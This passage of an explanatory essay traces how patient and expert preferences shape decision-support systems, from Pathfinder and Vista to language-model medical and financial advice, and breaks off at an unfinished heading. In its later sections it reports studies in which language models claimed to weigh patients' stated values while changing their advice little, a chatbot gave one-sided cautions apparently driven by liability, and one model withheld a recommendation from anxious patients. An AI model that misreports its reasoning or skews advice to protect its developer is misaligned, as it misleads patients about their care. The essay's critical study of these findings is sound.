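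These recommendations also depend on utilities, but perhaps not very much. If a feature could distinguish mononucleosis from Hodgkin's disease with certainty, every patient would get the right diagnosis, and the expected utility would be 0.985 for both the stoical patient and the one who dreads treatment. The stoical patient would gain 0.018 and the other 0.045. Without the feature, the program would have given them opposite diagnoses, yet both should have it examined unless the examination is very expensive.

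To test this, the builders compared Pathfinder with the cruder version described earlier. That version's table gives a utility of 0 to confusing a benign disease with a malignant one and 1 to everything else. The two versions often recommended similar features, so the builders concluded that advice about evidence depended little on the utilities and let the program give it.

The test supports that conclusion somewhat. The crude table ignores thousands of distinctions that Nathwani had made, and if they had mattered much, the recommendations should have differed more. But the builders call the study informal, and "often similar" doesn't specify how often the recommendations differed or how much worse off a patient would have been when they did.

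A bigger weakness is that both tables treat missing a cancer as far worse than most other mistakes. The test therefore shows that simplifying one person's preferences makes little difference, but it doesn't cover the different preferences of a patient who fears treatment more than cancer. The builders' explanation is that the value of a feature depends on more things than the choice of diagnosis does. That isn't enough, because a calculation can have many inputs and still depend heavily on one of them.

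The evaluation also didn't vary the price of a micromort, which Pathfinder uses to convert the cost of an examination into a loss of utility. Suppose the chance of Hodgkin's disease has fallen to 1 in 10,000, and a \$500 test would show whether the patient has it. With the stoical patient's utilities, the test gains $0.0001 \times (0.85 - 0.40)$, or 45 micromorts. At Nathwani's \$20 per micromort, that is worth \$900, so the program should recommend the test. For a patient whose price is \$5, it is worth \$225, so the program should suggest stopping. With the crude table, the test gains 100 micromorts, worth \$2,000 at Nathwani's price, so the program would also recommend it. That agreement doesn't show whether the program would give the right advice to the patient whose price is \$5.

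A pathologist can examine many of Pathfinder's features at almost no expense just by looking at the same slide again, so the builders' decision seems reasonable for those features. For an expensive or painful test, they would have needed to collect utilities from a range of real patients and count the cases in which the advice changed.

The program was still useful. In a formal evaluation, its diagnoses were at least as accurate as the expert's, and about 200 pathologists were using the commercial version by the early 1990s.

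### Rules and decision analysis on the same task

Pathfinder's builders moved from rules to decision theory over several years, so it is hard to tell which improvements came from representing preferences separately. For *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, Henrion and Cooley (1987) built two systems for diagnosing and treating root disorders in apple trees. One was rule-based, with rules that form a network from evidence to conclusions, and the other used decision theory in the form of an influence diagram.

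The approaches differed in how they represented uncertainty and preferences, in how much effort they took, and in their builders' attitudes to experts. Builders of rule-based systems treated an expert's reasoning as the ideal to copy, while decision analysts considered unaided human reasoning unreliable and tried to improve on it. Henrion and colleagues later cited the experiment to support the claim that decision analysts model preferences explicitly, whereas rule-based systems leave them implicit or omit them. A comparison on one task can illustrate this difference, but it can't establish how much it improves the advice.

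In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013, first published in 1988), Kalagnanam and Henrion compared the performance of two methods on a narrower problem, choosing which tests to run on a faulty motorcycle engine. One method used rules of thumb from expert mechanics. The other calculated the best sequence of tests from estimates of how likely each part was to have failed and how long each test took. They found that the calculated sequence reduced the expected time to a diagnosis.

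An invented example shows why estimates of both probability and time matter. Suppose the fault is in the carburettor with probability 0.6 and in the spark plug with probability 0.4. Checking the carburettor takes 30 minutes, and checking the spark plug takes 5. A mechanic who checks the carburettor first takes $30 + 0.4 \times 5 = 32$ minutes on average to find the fault. Checking the spark plug first takes $5 + 0.6 \times 30 = 23$ minutes. The evidence points to the carburettor, but a mechanic who wants to save time should start with the spark plug. This is an easy case for decision analysis because everyone wants to save time, which is easy to measure, so we can learn little from the experiment about patients who want different things.

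Bradshaw and Boose, who criticized MYCIN's tetracycline rule, wanted builders to collect preferences while interviewing the expert. Their tool, Aquinas, asked an expert to name possible solutions to a problem and the traits that distinguish them, and then to rate each solution on each trait in a grid. A grid for antibiotics might show that one drug is cheap but hard on the stomach and that another is expensive but gentle. Two experts could agree on every rating and still recommend different drugs, so Bradshaw and Boose proposed using techniques from decision analysis to add preferences to the grid. Their example shows that this can be done, but not that it leads to better advice.

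### Arguments in place of utilities

All of these decision-analytic designs require numbers that people may be unable or unwilling to give. John Fox and Simon Parsons, who worked on medical decision systems, tried to keep evidence and preferences apart without such numbers. Their paper *On using arguments for reasoning about actions and values* begins with a logic in which an argument can support a belief without proving it. Each argument has a conclusion, grounds and a sign. A plus sign means there is some reason to accept the conclusion, and a double plus means the reason is conclusive.

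Some builders proposed one system for arguments about beliefs, another for arguments about values, and a third to combine the two. They had first considered using the same logic for beliefs and actions, but "support" has different senses in "these symptoms support a diagnosis of cancer" and "these conditions support the use of chemotherapy". The symptoms may mislead a doctor about whether the patient has cancer. The case for chemotherapy also depends on the claim that cancer is intolerable, which isn't uncertain in the same way.

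In their main example, a patient has polyps in the colon, and surgery could remove them.

- The arguments about beliefs are that the patient has polyps, that polyps may lead to cancer, that cancer may lead to death, that surgery prevents this, and that surgery has side effects.
- The arguments about values are that death is intolerable and that it is desirable to avoid the side effects.

The combined system uses both lists to construct one argument for surgery and one against it. It also constructs an argument that the side effects are preferable to death, and another that no remaining argument would rule out the operation. It then commits to surgery.

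Fox and Parsons explicitly exclude arguments that recommend an action from beliefs alone, such as "the patient has cancer, and surgery prevents cancer, so we should carry out surgery". Every recommendation must depend on at least one basic statement that something is good or bad, labelled with its justification, which can be as simple as "because I say so" or "because the law says so". A doctor who rejects the advice can trace it back to that statement and see whether they disagree with it.

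The separation also lets the system treat conflicts about beliefs differently from conflicts about values. If two arguments about beliefs conflict, at least one contains a mistake, because the world can't be both ways, but two arguments about values may conflict without either being mistaken. Fox and Parsons give the example of euthanasia, where an absolute prohibition on killing can conflict with the claim that a loved one's pain is intolerable. Their system marks the conflict as unresolved rather than cancelling one argument against the other, and someone has to bring in a further consideration from outside.

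It is harder to weigh one thing against another without numbers. Fox and Parsons, in *Arguing about beliefs and actions*, describe a simple method, used in essentially this form by a system called Proforma, that counts the arguments for a conclusion unless one of them is conclusive. This assumes that the arguments are equally strong. If a system used the same method for actions, it would reject surgery, because pain and a scar are two arguments against it and the chance of death is only one argument for it. The chance of death would not override the count, because the polyps only *may* be fatal and the argument is therefore not conclusive.

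The extra argument that side effects are preferable to death avoids this result, but it leaves out how likely each one is. In the example, surgery is certain to cause side effects, while death without it is only possible. If 1 in 5 such patients would die without surgery, most people would accept the side effects. Many would not accept them if the risk were 1 in 100,000. The arguments and their signs are the same in both cases, so the system would recommend surgery in both. Fox and Parsons acknowledge that much remains to be done on the foundations. Their method is very good at showing which value judgment a recommendation depends on, but a system that weighs small risks against certain harms still needs at least rough numbers.

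### Systems that only report

A system may need preferences even if it only reports probabilities and leaves every recommendation to people. Pathfinder's list of diseases comes close to this kind of report. But a system that monitors something complicated has far more to report than anyone can read, and choosing what to show requires preferences.

NASA's flight engineers faced this problem when they monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. They tracked pressures, temperatures, voltages and other readings on crowded screens, and sometimes had to act at once. Letting an engine burn continue during a fault could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping it too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes Vista, a system that went into service at Mission Control in 1993. When the probability of a fault exceeds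 a small threshold, Vista lists the possible faults in order of likelihood. It also ranks possible actions by expected utility, but even without that ranking, its builders would have had to decide what to show on the screen.

Choosing the threshold involves a value judgment, because a low one distracts the engineers with false alarms and a high one may hide a real fault. Ordering the list involves one too. Suppose the probability of a broken sensor is 0.6 and that of a fuel leak is 0.02. Sorting by probability puts the sensor first. But if a minute's delay costs 1 unit when the sensor is broken and 1,000 units when fuel is leaking, the expected costs are 0.6 and 20, so the engineer should look at the leak first. Vista's designers also developed a way to prioritize faults by the expected cost of delay, which requires utilities as well as probabilities.

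Horvitz and Barry then worked out how to calculate the value of showing an engineer one more reading. The computer already has all the readings, so it can use them to calculate the expected utility of any action. It finds the action the engineer would choose from the readings now on the screen, and the action the engineer would choose if the extra reading appeared. The value of showing that reading is the second action's expected utility minus the first's, which is zero if the engineer would do the same thing either way. The system can also subtract the utility lost to the time spent reading. The basic calculation assumes that engineers choose the best action for the information they see, so Horvitz and Barry also proposed models of how engineers actually respond.

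Even a display that shows everything influences the decision. Horvitz and Barry cite psychological research suggesting that people can consider only about five to nine items at once, and fewer in a crisis, so a full screen can delay the decision that matters. A complete report is a good way to leave the decision to a pathologist with a short list of diseases and an hour to think, but an engineer with thirty seconds will act on whatever the builder has made easiest to see.

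*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies the report-only idea to much more powerful systems. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. The system could also check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow some actions that a limit of 1 in a million would block, and even perfectly accurate estimates wouldn't show which limit to choose.

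## How do preferences enter systems that learn from data?

Pathfinder's builders put their expert's preferences in a table that anyone could read and change. Most systems that learn from data have no such table. A training program adjusts the system's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The builders write no rules about teeth or hearing, but they decide what the system should learn to predict and how much each kind of mistake counts, and both decisions depend on preferences.

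### Choosing what to predict

The outcome a model learns to predict is its *label*. Suppose a hospital can offer extra care after surgery to 100 patients a year and wants a model to choose them. If the label is death within a year, the model will mostly pick frail patients. If the label is failure to return to work within a year, it will pick more builders with bad backs. Each model may predict its label very well, but no test of accuracy shows which one the hospital should use.

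A patient may then get advice based on an outcome that matters less to them than another. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* adds that a model may cover the wrong period or leave out the burden of the treatment itself.

Accuracy can also compete with other aims. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simple equation that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Hospitals use it for decisions such as who is eligible for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for Black patients because researchers had found that this made it more accurate. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay transplants. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy against fairness.

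### Pricing the errors

Training also needs a *loss function*, which assigns a number to each error according to how bad it is. The training program looks for the settings that make the total loss smallest.

For example, suppose 9 in 10 patients leave hospital after 2 days, and the tenth stays for 32. If the loss is the square of the error, the best single prediction is the average, 5 days, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. If the loss is the size of the error, the best prediction is the median, 2 days. A manager who has to find enough beds needs the average, but a patient who wants to know when to arrange a lift home is better off with the median.

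When missing a disease is dangerous, builders often make a missed case count for more than a false alarm. Suppose they give missed cases a weight of $w$, and a fraction $p$ of similar patients have the disease. With the loss function most often used for probabilities, the output that minimizes the loss is

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

If $w$ is 9 and 10% of similar patients have the disease, the model outputs 0.5. A doctor who knows the weight can convert this back to 10%, but one who reads it as an even chance will greatly overestimate the risk, like someone who read MYCIN's weight for *Pseudomonas* as a measure of how common it was. Builders can avoid this by training with equal weights and considering how serious each kind of error is only when they decide what to do with the probability.

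### Turning a score into an alert

If the hospital wants alerts instead of probabilities, someone has to choose a cut-off, which is the treatment threshold again and so depends on preferences. *Decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses the threshold to compare models. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, the usual statistical measures didn't directly show whether a model was useful in the clinic, and a full decision analysis was too unwieldy for regular use. The method gives each model a *net benefit*:

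$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

$TP$ is the number of true positives (ill patients whom the model flags), $FP$ the number of false positives (healthy patients whom it flags), $n$ the number of patients, and $t$ the threshold probability. The last factor is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. Someone whose threshold is 0.05 would accept 19 unnecessary interventions to catch one case, so each false positive offsets 1/19 of a true positive.

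In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. Test 1 finds 90 of them but also flags 300 healthy patients. Test 2 finds 70 and flags 100 healthy patients.

| Strategy | Net benefit at $t$ = 0.05 | Net benefit at $t$ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| Test 2 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Treat everyone | 0.053 | -0.125 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

Test 1 is better at the lower threshold and Test 2 at the higher one, although each test's counts are the same at both. Test 1 finds 20 more ill patients but also produces 200 more false positives, or 10 for each extra case. It is therefore better for anyone who would accept more than 10 unnecessary interventions to catch one case, which means a threshold below 1/11, or about 9%. Below a threshold of about 1.6%, treating everyone is better than using either test, and above about 41%, treating no one is better.

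These tests give fixed yes-or-no results. A later paper, also called *Decision curve analysis*, explains that when a model outputs probabilities, changing the threshold changes which patients it flags. The paper cites a comparison of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. Given one man with cancer and one without, the Sunnybrook model assigned the higher risk to the man with cancer 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the other model, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A man can't choose between the models from these facts alone, because the choice also depends on how much he minds an unnecessary biopsy.

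*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the gain from a true positive and the loss from a false one are usually unknown. Decision curves avoid this problem by showing net benefit over a range of thresholds, but researchers still have to choose the range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20% for bleeding after tonsil surgery, chosen to be above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the point where not acting would be unreasonable.

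The upper limit is openly a value judgment. The lower limit also involves one, though less obviously, because the usual bleeding rate doesn't determine when it is worth acting. The actions under consideration were closer monitoring or drugs that reduce bleeding. Monitoring might be cheap and harmless enough to offer to a patient whose risk is only 2%.

### Copying past decisions

A builder can also train a system to reproduce the decisions of experienced doctors. Each decision serves as a label, and it already combines a judgment about what is likely with somebody's preferences. MYCIN's builders got such judgments by interviewing experts, while a learned system gets them from records.

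A model that copies doctors' prescriptions can exaggerate the most common preference. Suppose 100 patients have the infection from the two-drug example. The 80 who cared most about avoiding the hospital got drug A, and the 20 who cared most about their hearing got drug B. Their doctors asked all of them what they wanted, but the records contain only prescriptions and test results, and the test results are identical. A model that predicts the most likely prescription will choose drug A for all 100. It matches the doctors' prescriptions for 80 patients but chooses the wrong drug for the 20 who cared most about their hearing.

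Researchers use this kind of agreement to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, a study of 100 cancer patients, ChatGPT agreed with a hospital's panel of specialists 76.4% of the time. They disagreed mainly when ChatGPT's recommendation didn't account for factors specific to the patient. High agreement suggests that a model can identify the standard treatments. It is weaker evidence that the advice suits the patient, because the panel may have weighed the outcomes differently than the patient would.

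Builders could choose better records to train on. An episode of the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds with Nigam Shah, a professor who works on medical AI, opens with this suggestion, summed up as "care as it should be, not care as it is." This would remove many plain mistakes. But someone has to pick the good records, and a doctor who would risk a patient's hearing to avoid a long hospital stay will pick different ones from a doctor who wouldn't.

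### Ratings of answers

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Yu and colleagues describe two further stages. In the first, people write example answers for the model to imitate. In the second, people rank several of the model's answers to the same question, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns from these rankings to score new answers. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, although InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size.

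A reward model typically scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If 7 raters in 10 prefer an answer that recommends drug B to a similar one that recommends drug A, the first answer gets the higher score. Those 7 may hate the idea of losing any hearing, or they may overestimate the risk. Like the .8 in the tetracycline rule, the score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A language model trained on these scores becomes more likely to recommend drug B, including to patients who hate hospitals.

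### Putting preferences in the prompt

Users can add their own preferences in the prompt. Yu and colleagues illustrated this with a fairly short 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone. His hormone level peaked at 8 in a test for which the normal minimum is 10 in the United States and 7 in many other countries. Doctors may therefore disagree about the diagnosis, and also about whether a possible 2 cm of height is worth two years of daily injections. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case three times, asking it to take the perspective of the boy's doctor, an insurance company and his parents.

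Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended treatment when asked to answer as a hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for denying it when asked to answer as an insurer. This single case, from an old model, shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may one day bleed. Each model received each case in four wordings, which produced 804 answers. Whatever the wording, each model most often advised leaving the aneurysm alone, in 52% to 66% of cases. The choice of treatment varied more with the wording. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, Gemini and ChatGPT each recommended clipping, an open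 operation, in 17 cases, and Claude did so in 9. When the prompt read as if the patient had written it, all three recommended clipping much less often. Claude also gave no definite recommendation in 13 cases when the patient expressed anxiety about treatment. A patient's anxiety may be a good reason to change the advice, but it is harder to see why switching from "she" to "I" should change it.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested the effect of stated preferences more directly. In 104 trials, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each advised on a cancer patient and a heart patient. The prompt gave either no preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. Each model scored how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3, and the other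 two averaged 2.

The patient's statement changed the score by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. This is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change, although Basu's text gives 3% to 7%, which is inconsistent with his index. For the eight statements that implied more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's score always moved in the expected direction, but Gemini's did so only 62.5% of the time. In every trial, all four models generated text saying they had taken the patient's values into account.

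Basu considers this contrast a form of misalignment, since a model may reassure the patient without changing its advice. That is a real danger, but the scores alone don't show that it happened here. A recommendation should change only when a preference crosses a break-even value, so a good adviser will often consider what the patient wants and still recommend the same thing. Judging whether the models' advice changed too little would require the break-even values for these two patients. More cases, repeated runs of each prompt, and scoring by doctors would also help.

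Basu also changed the instructions to GPT-5.2. Asking it to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the average shift, while asking it to score each treatment against several criteria, rather like a small decision analysis, increased it from 0.167 to 0.229 of the maximum. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In finance, models may follow a stated preference too closely. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that the models' investment advice depended almost entirely on how much risk people said they would tolerate, and made little use of facts about their age, income, or how soon they would need the money. Someone who enjoys risk but has to pay for a house next year could lose the deposit by following such advice.

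### What do models favour by default?

A model's advice favours some outcomes over others even when the prompt states no preference. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama tended towards low-risk investments, while GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. According to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers have paid comparatively little attention to medical decisions that are difficult because of an ethical trade-off rather than an uncertain fact.

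In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 50 dilemmas in which a doctor could reasonably make either of two recommendations. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharge them. Physicians reviewed every case. Twelve models then answered each case 10 times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once.

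The researchers labelled each recommendation according to whether it promoted, violated or was neutral towards four values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They then estimated how much weight each model and physician gave to these values:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

Here $p$ is the proportion of answers that choose a given recommendation, $w_v$ is the weight of value $v$, and $\Delta_v$ is how much better that recommendation does on $v$ than the alternative, on a scale from -2 to 2. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for autonomy and 0.5 for avoiding harm, and the two recommendations do equally well on the other two values. If discharge promotes autonomy but violates harm avoidance, and holding the patient does the opposite, the right-hand side for discharge is $2 \times 1.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The formula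 then predicts that about 88% of answers will recommend discharge.

With the weights converted to shares that add up to 100%, autonomy's share was 43.7% for physicians as a group and between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These four models were further from the group than 95% of the individual physicians were, but the other eight were within the physicians' range.

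The exact shares depend heavily on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the recommendations, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time, and the new labels changed the most important value for 6 of the 12 models. Which models were closest to the physicians changed less. The shares also aren't utilities, because a label can record that autonomy is at stake but not how much of it. Nobody can therefore calculate from the shares what risk of suicide a model would accept to avoid holding a patient involuntarily.

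These defaults can affect treatment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a month-long experiment covering over 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 87.6% of the time, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

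Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share including a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so Chen and colleagues estimate that its effects on those patients were about five times larger.

Each warning about side effects may have been accurate. But tests can also be expensive and raise false alarms, and patients who hear mostly about the harms of drugs are likely to ask for fewer drugs and more tests. Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to developers' concern about liability, and point out that OpenAI's guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal harm. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare chatbots with different guidelines. A doctor who thought patients took too many antibiotics might give the same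 warnings for the patients' sake. The researchers don't try to judge whether patients were better off overall.

### Do models ask before they recommend?

A model that asked patients what mattered to them would rely less on its defaults. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests for this by giving assistants questions that leave out something crucial. An assistant loses 4 points out of 10 if it asks for clarification but misses the most critical unknown. In the two-drug example, asking about allergies would be sensible, but an assistant that didn't ask how the patient felt about hearing loss would have missed the most critical unknown.

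*Beyond expert users* (2026) tested models as shopping assistants for simulated customers. The models used all their available turns, but none discovered more than 54% of the customer's preferences. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked customers to confirm what they had already clearly said. No model explained technical features without being asked, though beginners may need such explanations before they can form preferences about those features. Patients choosing between unfamiliar drugs are also beginners, although medicine is very different from shopping.

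Human doctors don't always ask patients what they prefer either. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?* reviewed studies that scored consultations from 0 to 100 for how much the doctor involved the patient. In the 21 studies of doctors without special training, the median score was 16.

### Does a learned model have preferences?

Advice can imply preferences even if the system giving it doesn't want anything. The tetracycline rule had no wants, but following it meant giving up some chance of a cure to keep a child's teeth white. A language model may well have none either, since it produces text that resembles its training data and the responses its raters liked, but we can still test what trade-offs its recommendations imply.

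For example, a researcher could describe the two-drug case to a model, keep the chance of a long hospital stay with drug B at 15%, and gradually raise the risk of hearing loss with drug A from zero. If the recommendation switches from A to B at 3%, the advice implies that 15 long hospital stays are about as bad as 3 cases of hearing loss. On the scale used earlier, this gives the hospital stay a utility of 80. Other combinations of beliefs and utilities could produce the same switch, in a model or a person, but a patient who rates the hospital stay at 50 or 90 would have reason to be careful with the advice.

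*AI Financial Advice* (2026) does something similar with advice about saving. It looks for the preferences with which a standard economic model of lifetime saving best matches a language model's recommendations. People who follow the language model's advice would spend their savings more slowly in retirement than people in the economic model. This could imply a strong preference for security. But the paper also suggests that the language model may recommend a high savings target because people tend to fall short of their targets, which would reflect a belief about behaviour rather than a preference for security.

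Such tests are useful only if the implied trade-offs are fairly consistent, and on repeated questions they are. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least 9 times out of 10 in 82% of the cases. In three models they tested, asking again changed 3% of decisions, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%.

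Models that choose X over Y and Y over Z also usually choose X over Z. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this and reported scores from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to some of each model's choices, and these correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of its other choices across seven models. The paper also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model's answers to questions about outcomes may be a poor guide to what it does in other tasks.

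More demanding tests find more inconsistency. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used 100 series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before. They compared every statement with 30 unrelated ones, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a better outcome over an unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses a worse outcome from the same series over that statement. On average across 16 model versions, this held for 59.5% of the comparisons. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a model trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the figure for most models but lowered it for GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

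This is a strict standard, because a drop from 10 choices in 20 to 9 is enough to fail. A statement's position in its series still predicted the models' choices well. When the models chose directly between two statements from the same series, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models did worst on statements about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, and best on statements about life and species.

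Random variation probably explains some of the failures but not all. If a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, and its choices come from one ranking plus random noise, it should choose X over Z at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule more often than noise would explain when choosing whom to save in moral dilemmas. The paper also found that several rankings predicted choices better than one did.

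Numerical answers are also unreliable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models about preferences in different ways that should have led to the same dollar values. All six failed the overall test, and the discrepancies were sometimes large enough to change which of two offers ranked higher.

A builder can therefore usually predict a model's advice when one option is clearly better by the model's usual trade-offs, but should be more careful when the options are close. Suppose the model in the two-drug test switches to drug B at a 3% risk of hearing loss with one wording and at 6% with another. The first threshold implies a utility of 80 for the long hospital stay, and the second a utility of 60. The wording makes no difference if the risk is 1% or 10%. At the actual risk of 5%, the patient gets drug B with the first wording and drug A with the second.

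## Whose preferences should a system use, and how should it show them?

A builder who keeps preferences in a separate table still has to decide whose preferences go into it. The patient is the obvious candidate, but the specialist who helps build the system, the insurer that pays for the treatment and the public also have some claim. They can prefer different actions given the same evidence.

Suppose a hospital can treat the infection from the two-drug example with either of two further drugs, C and D. (The numbers are invented.)

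| Drug | Patients with hearing loss, per 100 | Patients with three more weeks in hospital, per 100 | Later resistant infections in other people, per 100 patients | Cost to the insurer per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | \$2,000 |
| B | 0 | 15 | 3 | \$5,500 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 | \$800 |
| D | 1 | 14 | 0 | \$4,300 |

The music lover, the specialist, the insurer and a public health agency all accept every figure in the table, but each recommends a different drug. If hearing loss counts as a loss of 100 points, the music lover counts a long hospital stay as 10, so drug B has the smallest expected loss, at 1.5 points, followed by drug D at 2.4. The specialist has seen patients catch new infections during long stays and counts a stay as 50 points, which makes drug A best, with an expected loss of 5 points against 7 or more for the others. The insurer considers only its own costs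 and favours drug C. The public health agency counts a long stay as 30 points and each later resistant infection as 100, so it favours drug D, with an expected loss of 5.2 points against 7.5 for drug B.

The patient has the best claim to judge how bad hearing loss or a hospital stay would be, because the patient has to live with it. The specialist may know better what a long stay is like, which is why Pathfinder used Nathwani's utilities. But the specialist can describe the stay and let the patient decide how bad it would be.

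For every 100 patients who take drug C instead of drug B, the insurer saves \$470,000, 13 fewer patients have a long hospital stay, and 6 more lose some hearing. The insurer has a legitimate reason to care about the savings, because the money comes from other members' premiums and could pay for other people's treatment. But the savings don't make drug C better for the patient. People who may later catch a resistant infection also have an interest in the choice, although they aren't present when it is made.

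The hospital can respect these claims by deciding which drugs to offer and letting the patient choose among them. If it withdraws every drug that causes more than 3 resistant infections per 100 patients, B and D remain. The patient who hates hospitals would have chosen A, with an expected loss of 5 points, but now does best with B, with an expected loss of 7.5. The system should tell this patient that the hospital withdrew drug A to protect other people, and should not say that drug B is the best treatment for them, because that would be false.

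### Value-flexible systems

The builders of IBM's Watson for Oncology decided in advance that it would rank cancer treatments by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system, which showed doctors the ranked list with treatments coloured green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects that this ranking serves a single aim, a longer life, whatever the patient's own aims are. She fears that systems with "fixed and covert" values will bring back medicine in which doctors decided for their patients. This worry dates back to the argument about MYCIN, and she quotes a 1987 article in the journal that published her paper, which held that computer support must not violate the patient's autonomy.

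In another invented example, one treatment gives a patient 14 more months of life, 6 of them with severe nausea, and another gives 12 months without nausea. A patient who considers a month with nausea worth less than two-thirds of a good month should choose the second treatment. Ranking by length of life would place the first treatment higher for every patient, including this one.

McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine Watson's ranking instead of being a reaction to it. This answers a possible defence of Watson, that the ranking was only a starting point for doctor and patient to discuss. The order needn't matter if the patient hears about both treatments, but a busy doctor may discuss the green treatments and never reach the amber ones.

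Advice ranked by survival favours one outcome over another, so it isn't neutral even when the patient makes the decision. This weakens the related defence that Watson gave advice and left the decision to people, although advising and deciding are different. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) revisit the debate between McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci over such systems.

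McDougall wants systems to be *value-flexible*, which means that each patient's values can shape the ranking. She borrows the idea partly from a simulation for urban planners. Its designers let each group judge the alternatives by what it cared about, rather than favouring any group's values in advance. She leaves open how a medical version would work, including whether it could adjust when a patient's priorities change during an illness.

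Breast cancer screening is a simpler case, because the program's main output is one number, the probability of cancer. The developer can hide that number and print "recall" above a fixed threshold, show the number and leave the threshold to the doctor and patient, or adjust the threshold to the patient. A fixed threshold of 3% implies, by the formula for the treatment threshold, that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. A woman who would accept 100 unnecessary recalls to find one cancer has a threshold of about 1%, and one who would accept only 10 has a threshold of about 9%. The program would recall both women if each had a 5% chance of cancer, although the second would prefer not to be recalled, and neither if each had a 2% chance, although the first would want to be.

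Advocates of adjustable thresholds have suggested a questionnaire like those financial advisers use to measure attitudes to risk. It might ask whether a woman would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour or risk missing a cancer. The advocates recognize that the wording may influence the answers, and that a woman who usually dreads false alarms may feel differently in a particular case, so she must be able to override her profile. She also needs to understand overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed her.

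The same advocates surveyed American patient groups. Most respondents accepted some use of AI, but only if a person also read the scan. Most also worried that a doctor or program might deal with uncertainty about their scan without considering their preferences. People who join patient groups probably want more say than the average patient does, so the survey is weak evidence about how many women would fill in the questionnaire.

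### When is a fixed default better?

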